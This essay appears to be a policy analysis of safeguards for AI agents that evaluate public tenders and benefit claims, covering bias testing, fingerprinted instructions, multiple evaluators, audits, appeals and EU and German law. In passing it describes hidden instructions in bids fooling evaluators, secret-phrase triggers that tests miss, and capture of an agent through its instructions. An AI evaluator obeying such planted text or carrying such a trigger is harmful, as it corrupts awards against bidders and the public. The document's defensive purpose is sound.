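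Paired tests let an office look for unwanted preferences before it relies on an agent. If 5,000 pairs that differ only in the bidder's home town produce no change of winner, the office can be 95% confident that changing the town would change the winner in fewer than about 0.06% of similar files. Published test scores are a poor substitute. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents and found none that met all its criteria, which included realistic public-sector tasks and measures of cost and fairness. An office has to repeat its own tests whenever the supplier changes the model, and the tests still won't find a preference that appears only when a bid contains a secret phrase.

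Publishing the agent's instructions protects against capture, but it also helps bidders rehearse. A city can reduce this conflict by publishing a digital fingerprint of the instructions before the deadline and the full text after the award. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text. Changing one comma produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to a long text. If someone changes the instructions during the tender, even for a day, the logged version won't match the fingerprint. But the fingerprint doesn't show that the original instructions were fair, and a bidder with a contact in the office might still see them early.

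### While the agent is marking

Suppose three evaluators built on different companies' models give B marks of 70, 72 and 98. The average is 80, but the median is 72. If the office uses the median, somebody has to fool or capture two evaluators to move the mark far. The 98 also gives the office a reason to look more closely.

If a hidden instruction fools each of the three models independently one time in ten, it will fool at least two of them in only 2.8% of tenders. Real models are less independent. The ten that Bone and colleagues studied rejected many of the same people. All three evaluators would also undervalue A if the search tool left out A's maintenance plan. Using three models triples the cost of reading, which is still small compared with the value of most contracts.

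The person who configures an AI evaluator shouldn't also use it to award contracts, and no single agency should hold as many points of control as AKSHI does in Albania. A city could have its IT department configure the evaluator, its purchasing office award the contracts and its auditor control the log. A briber would then need more accomplices, unless all three offices answer to the same mayor.

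German agencies already separate some of these roles, and this slows them down. Officials told Schmitz and colleagues that data protection and security units can veto a project. Project teams often saw these units as adversaries, and some reduced a project's scope before consulting them. A small town may not have enough skilled staff to separate the roles, and might have to share an auditor with its neighbours.

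Some separation should apply to software too. *Government by AI* (2025), from the anti-corruption research centre U4, describes a hypothetical case in which companies ask a procurement chatbot what losing bidders did right and use the answers to tailor their applications. An agent that helps bidders fill in forms therefore shouldn't have access to past evaluations or rival bids.

Escalation sends uncertain cases to an official. For benefits, an agent could be allowed to grant claims but not refuse them. A tender has only one winner, so the city needs a different test. It can check whether the same firm would win without the judged marks. If so, mistakes in those marks didn't decide the award. If not, officials should read the leading bids themselves. The city should also escalate highly unusual marks, since a successful injection might produce a wide winning margin rather than a narrow one.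 Caputo similarly suggests requiring human approval when an AI system proposes a huge shift in how a company allocates its safety testers.

The main drawback of escalation is delay. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *BMI plant* that Germany's interior ministry wants the law to treat permits as granted after three months, and expects this to save €226 million. Such a deadline stops an office from using delay as a hidden refusal. But it also gives a corrupt official a new way to favour a friend, by leaving a weak application undecided until the deadline passes.

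### Keeping the evidence

A complete record contains everything an auditor needs for a rerun, along with any discarded outputs and the reference data as it stood that day. Without the original data, an auditor may check B's award against a delivery record that somebody has since corrected. The *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda*, a reform plan that Germany's federal and state governments agreed in December 2025, covers offices that retrieve data from a shared source instead of keeping copies. They must be able to retrieve the data as it stood on a given date, so that people can check decisions later.

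Storing all this is cheap, but few of the agencies in the study by Schmitz and colleagues had logging rules specific to AI. Records fail as a safeguard when the people under suspicion can edit them or only the supplier holds them. The city auditor should receive a copy as the agent works. The contract should also require the supplier to keep the model version available for reruns until the deadline for challenges has passed.

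### Random audits

Suppose someone has tampered with 1% of an office's 10,000 yearly decisions. If auditors choose 300 files at random and always recognise tampering, the chance that they find at least one case is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If they recognise only half of the tampered files they open, the chance falls:

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%

They would need about 600 audits to get back to 95%. If each audit takes six hours, 300 audits take 1,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

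Those are the chances of discovering that something is wrong, but any one tampered file has only a 3% chance of being in the sample. An official who does a single favour for a cousin might accept that risk, unless the penalty is more than 30 times the gain.

Random audits are much better at exposing a captured AI agent than at exposing corrupt officials. Catching one official may reveal nothing about the next. But if one sentence in an agent's instructions changed all 100 tampered decisions, auditors who find one of those decisions may also find the sentence. They can then rerun the year's files without that sentence to look for the others.

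Tenders need a different approach because offices award fewer of them. If only one of the 300 contracts a city awards in a year is rigged, auditing 30 at random has a one in ten chance of including it. The city would do better to audit every contract above a certain value and sample the rest.

Auditors can choose files that look suspicious, but people may learn which features attract attention. U4 warns that a model trained only on prosecuted corruption cases could miss the kinds that nobody has detected. Under a plan by Germany's federal and state governments, from early 2027 officials would usually check only a sample of municipalities' reports on grants of up to €250,000, chosen by risk criteria and sometimes also by chance. Random selection is worth keeping even if it finds fewer problems per file, because nobody can learn how to avoid it.

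Evidence from human corruption suggests that audits reduce it but don't eliminate it. For *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied over 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%, but the government told randomly chosen villages that it would certainly audit them. Olken measured the missing money by comparing what villages claimed to have spent with engineers' estimates of what the roads should have cost, based on samples dug from the finished roads. The promise of an audit cut the missing share of spending by about eight percentage points, from around 28%.

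Most of the missing money therefore stayed missing even when officials knew that auditors were coming. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, apparently as a substitute for stealing materials, which had become riskier. Auditors of an AI evaluator should expect the same kind of shift, for example from inflated marks to tailored specifications.

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities for audit by public lottery. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that auditors had visited before with those they were visiting for the first time. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8%, which the paper attributes mainly to officials' greater fear of legal penalties. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) studied an experiment that raised some Brazilian municipalities'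 yearly chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Corruption in purchasing fell, but the quality of health services did not clearly improve.

These effects come from fear of punishment, so audits of an AI agent can deter only the people who write its instructions and supply its data, and only if someone prosecutes them.

Badly designed audits can also make purchasing worse. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that audited Chilean agencies later held fewer auctions and made more direct purchases. Auctions had more procedural steps for auditors to criticise, so officials were safer using the less open procedure. If auditors check AI-assisted tenders for missing log entries but barely look at other purchases, officials will have a similar reason to avoid the AI system, even though it keeps better records.

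In its account of the Punjab experiment, VoxDev recommends giving officials more autonomy before a purchase and auditing them rigorously afterwards. The experiment supports the first recommendation more directly than the second, because it didn't vary how closely anyone checked purchases later. An AI agent's complete records should at least make later checks easier.

### Reasons and appeals

Under EU procurement law, a losing bidder can ask why it lost and what advantages the winning bid had. On larger contracts, the public authority must normally wait at least ten days after announcing its choice before it signs. The wait matters because an award is much harder to reverse once work has begun.

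Reasons are most useful when the losing bidder can check them. A letter to firm A should give both firms' marks for each criterion and cite the pages each mark was based on. The office can also rerun the agent with one fact changed, such as adding a guaranteed repair time to A's bid, and tell A whether that would have won it the contract. Trade secrets and the risk of helping a cartel will limit how much A can see.

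Reasons are of little use unless people can appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. That person must be able to make a new decision, not just send the file back to the same system, as some Australian tribunals have to do. Reviewers should also form their own view before seeing the agent's mark, so that the mark doesn't influence them.

Some people can't appeal or are afraid to, like the Albanian firms that prosecutors say withdrew their appeals under threat. Random audits partly protect them. A city could also let its auditor challenge a contract award, so that an appeal doesn't depend on a firm that may be afraid to file one.

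### Germany and Austria

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows a fully automated administrative act only if another law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An agent could therefore charge a fee set by a table, but it couldn't decide alone whether hardship justifies waiving the fee. The ban covers only full automation, so it doesn't apply if an official signs the agent's recommendation, however briefly the official looked at it.

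Social benefits have their own provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. It allows full automation if nothing about the case needs an official's attention. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would have missed, such as those in a letter about a flood. Robodebt would have broken this rule because it ignored evidence that claimants had already supplied.

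Germany's federal and state governments want to loosen the ban. They agreed to amend their administrative procedure acts by the end of 2027 so that authorities may use AI unless a law forbids it, and they named section 35a as one of the provisions to change.

Bavaria has moved faster. Its state parliament has passed the government's July 2026 bill, the *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Bayerischer Landtag, 2026). According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the law lets AI make discretionary decisions in all kinds of administrative procedure. The minister responsible, Florian Herrmann, named grants, procurement, market licences and simple building permits as sensible first uses.

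The Greens called the Bavarian law a "blank cheque" without limits or the transparency citizens need, and the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits. Herrmann replied that courts also overturn decisions made by people. That is true, but a court reviewing a discretionary decision asks which considerations the authority weighed. If an agent made the decision, its written reasons may not show what it weighed.

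In September 2026 Austria's lower house voted to let authorities issue written decisions fully automatically, using either fixed rules or AI. Until then, a person had to approve each decision. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the state secretary for digitalisation gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026) reports that the bill also provides for benefits that people receive without applying, and mentions automatic family allowance as a model. Where the state already holds the facts, paying automatically removes the application, which claimants could embellish or officials could delay.

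### The GDPR and the AI Act

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions when the person explicitly consents, when the decision is necessary for a contract, and when a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Bavaria and Austria can rely on the last exception only if their laws provide such safeguards, so the Greens' complaint, if accurate, could also become a legal problem.

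A decision can fall under Article 22 even if an official signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator's recommendation could count as the decision if officials nearly always follow it. The court's test depends on how people use the output, whereas section 35a depends on whether the authority fully automated the act.

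In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. An office with complete records can produce that kind of explanation by rerunning its agent with different data. If the supplier claims a trade secret, a court or regulator can see the material and decide what the person may know.

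The EU's AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including those that filter or evaluate job applicants and those that public authorities use to decide who may receive, keep or have to repay essential benefits. The Act's duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their existing systems into compliance.

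Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to test accuracy, build in automatic logs and design for human oversight. A public body that uses one will have to assign competent people to oversee it, assess its effects on fundamental rights and tell the people concerned. People seriously affected by a decision will be able to demand a clear explanation of the AI's role in it. The public body must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if another law requires it. Six months is too short for the disputes described earlier, since Michigan was still reversing fraud findings more than a year after it stopped using MiDAS alone to make them.

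The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, so suppliers have a reason to describe an agent that makes evaluations as one that only summarises. But systems that profile people, for example by assessing their work performance or finances, don't qualify for the exemption. This should rule out most agents that assess applicants or claimants.

Ordinary procurement mostly falls outside these rules. The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include evaluating companies' bids. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people rather than companies, although a self-employed bidder might be able to use it. German law treats an ordinary contract award as a private contract rather than an administrative act, so section 35a doesn't normally apply to it. In the United States, the memos on high-impact AI let agencies decide much of what counts as high-impact.

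A losing firm in Europe therefore has to rely mainly on procurement law, which requires authorities to treat bidders equally, publish their criteria and give reasons. Germany's procurement regulation adds that at least two representatives of the authority should normally take part in the award decision. A firm can use these duties without first proving that the authority used AI, although none of them was written with AI in mind.

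### What each safeguard protects

| Safeguard | Against favouritism | Against capture | For auditability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and weights published early | Prevents reweighting after bids arrive | Exposes changes to the criteria | Lets outsiders recompute totals |
| Agent finds facts, rule decides | Leaves officials no result to sell | Forces an interest to change the rule or the facts | Makes both steps checkable |
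| Cap on judged share | Limits the value of a false mark | Limits the value of controlling the agent | Reduces the part outsiders must take on trust |
| Identities removed | Hides who the friend is | Little | Little |
| Hidden text exposed | Blocks crude manipulation | Little | Gives officials and agent the same text |
| Paired tests | Find preferences for a name or place | Find general leanings, but not secret triggers | Let others repeat the test |
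| Instructions fingerprinted, then published | Prevents last-minute help for a friend | Reveals unauthorised edits | Shows which text was in force |
| Evaluators on different models | Limit the effect of one false mark | Make one supplier less powerful | Draw attention to disputed marks |
| Configuring separate from awarding | Requires more accomplices | Prevents one office from controlling everything | Protects the log from the people it covers |
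| Close cases escalated | Gives decisive marks a second look | Little | Provides an official who can testify |
| Complete records | Reveal repeated runs | Reveal changes to data and instructions | Make audits and appeals possible |
| Random audits | Rarely catch a single favour | Detect repeated tampering well | Check that the records are complete |
| Reasons for the loser | Expose false statements about bids | Little | Let the loser check the main facts |
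| Appeal with power to reverse | Can cancel a favoured award | Works if the reviewer is independent | Makes the office produce the file |

### A design for a mid-sized tender

Suppose a city wants to spend about €2 million on four years of bridge maintenance and expects five bids of 300 pages each. It could combine the safeguards like this:

1. The city publishes a draft specification and lets any firm object to a requirement. It then fixes the weights at 60 for price, 25 for checkable promises and 15 for judged quality.
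2. The IT department runs paired tests on old bids with three different models. It fixes the model versions and gives the city auditor the instructions, and the city publishes their fingerprint.
3. After the deadline, software removes names and exposes hidden text. The agents list each promise with its page, and an official checks every promise that could change the winner.
4. Each model marks the judged part of each bid ten times. The city averages each model's marks and takes the median of the three averages.
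5. If the same firm would win without the judged points, the purchasing office checks the calculation and awards the contract. Otherwise, two officials read the top two bids in full and write down their own marks before seeing the agents'. Their agreed marks decide the award.
6. Every loser receives its marks, the supporting page references and at least ten days to appeal to an independent reviewer.
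7. The city auditor, who has held a copy of the records from the start, audits every contract of this size and a random sample of smaller ones.

Suppose A bids 100 and B bids 110, and their checkable promises earn 70 and 80. Before the judged marks are added, A leads 77.5 to 74.5. The agents then give A 70 and B 92, which puts B ahead 88.3 to 88.0. The judged marks have changed the winner, so the two officials read both bids. If they give A 70 and B 85, A wins by 0.7 points. If they agree with the agents, B wins, and a court can ask the officials why.

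The agents' marking costs about $195, at $1.30 for each reading of a bid. Each official takes about 20 hours to read two bids, compared with 50 for all five. The city also pays for testing, audits and the time that firms spend objecting to the specification, so the design would be too expensive for a €20,000 order, which a simple price rule would suit better.

Someone could still rig this tender by choosing checkable promises that suit B, if no rival objected in time. Threats could also keep good firms from bidding, and then even an honest evaluation would choose B. The auditor could look for both problems by contacting every firm that downloaded the documents but didn't bid, and asking why.
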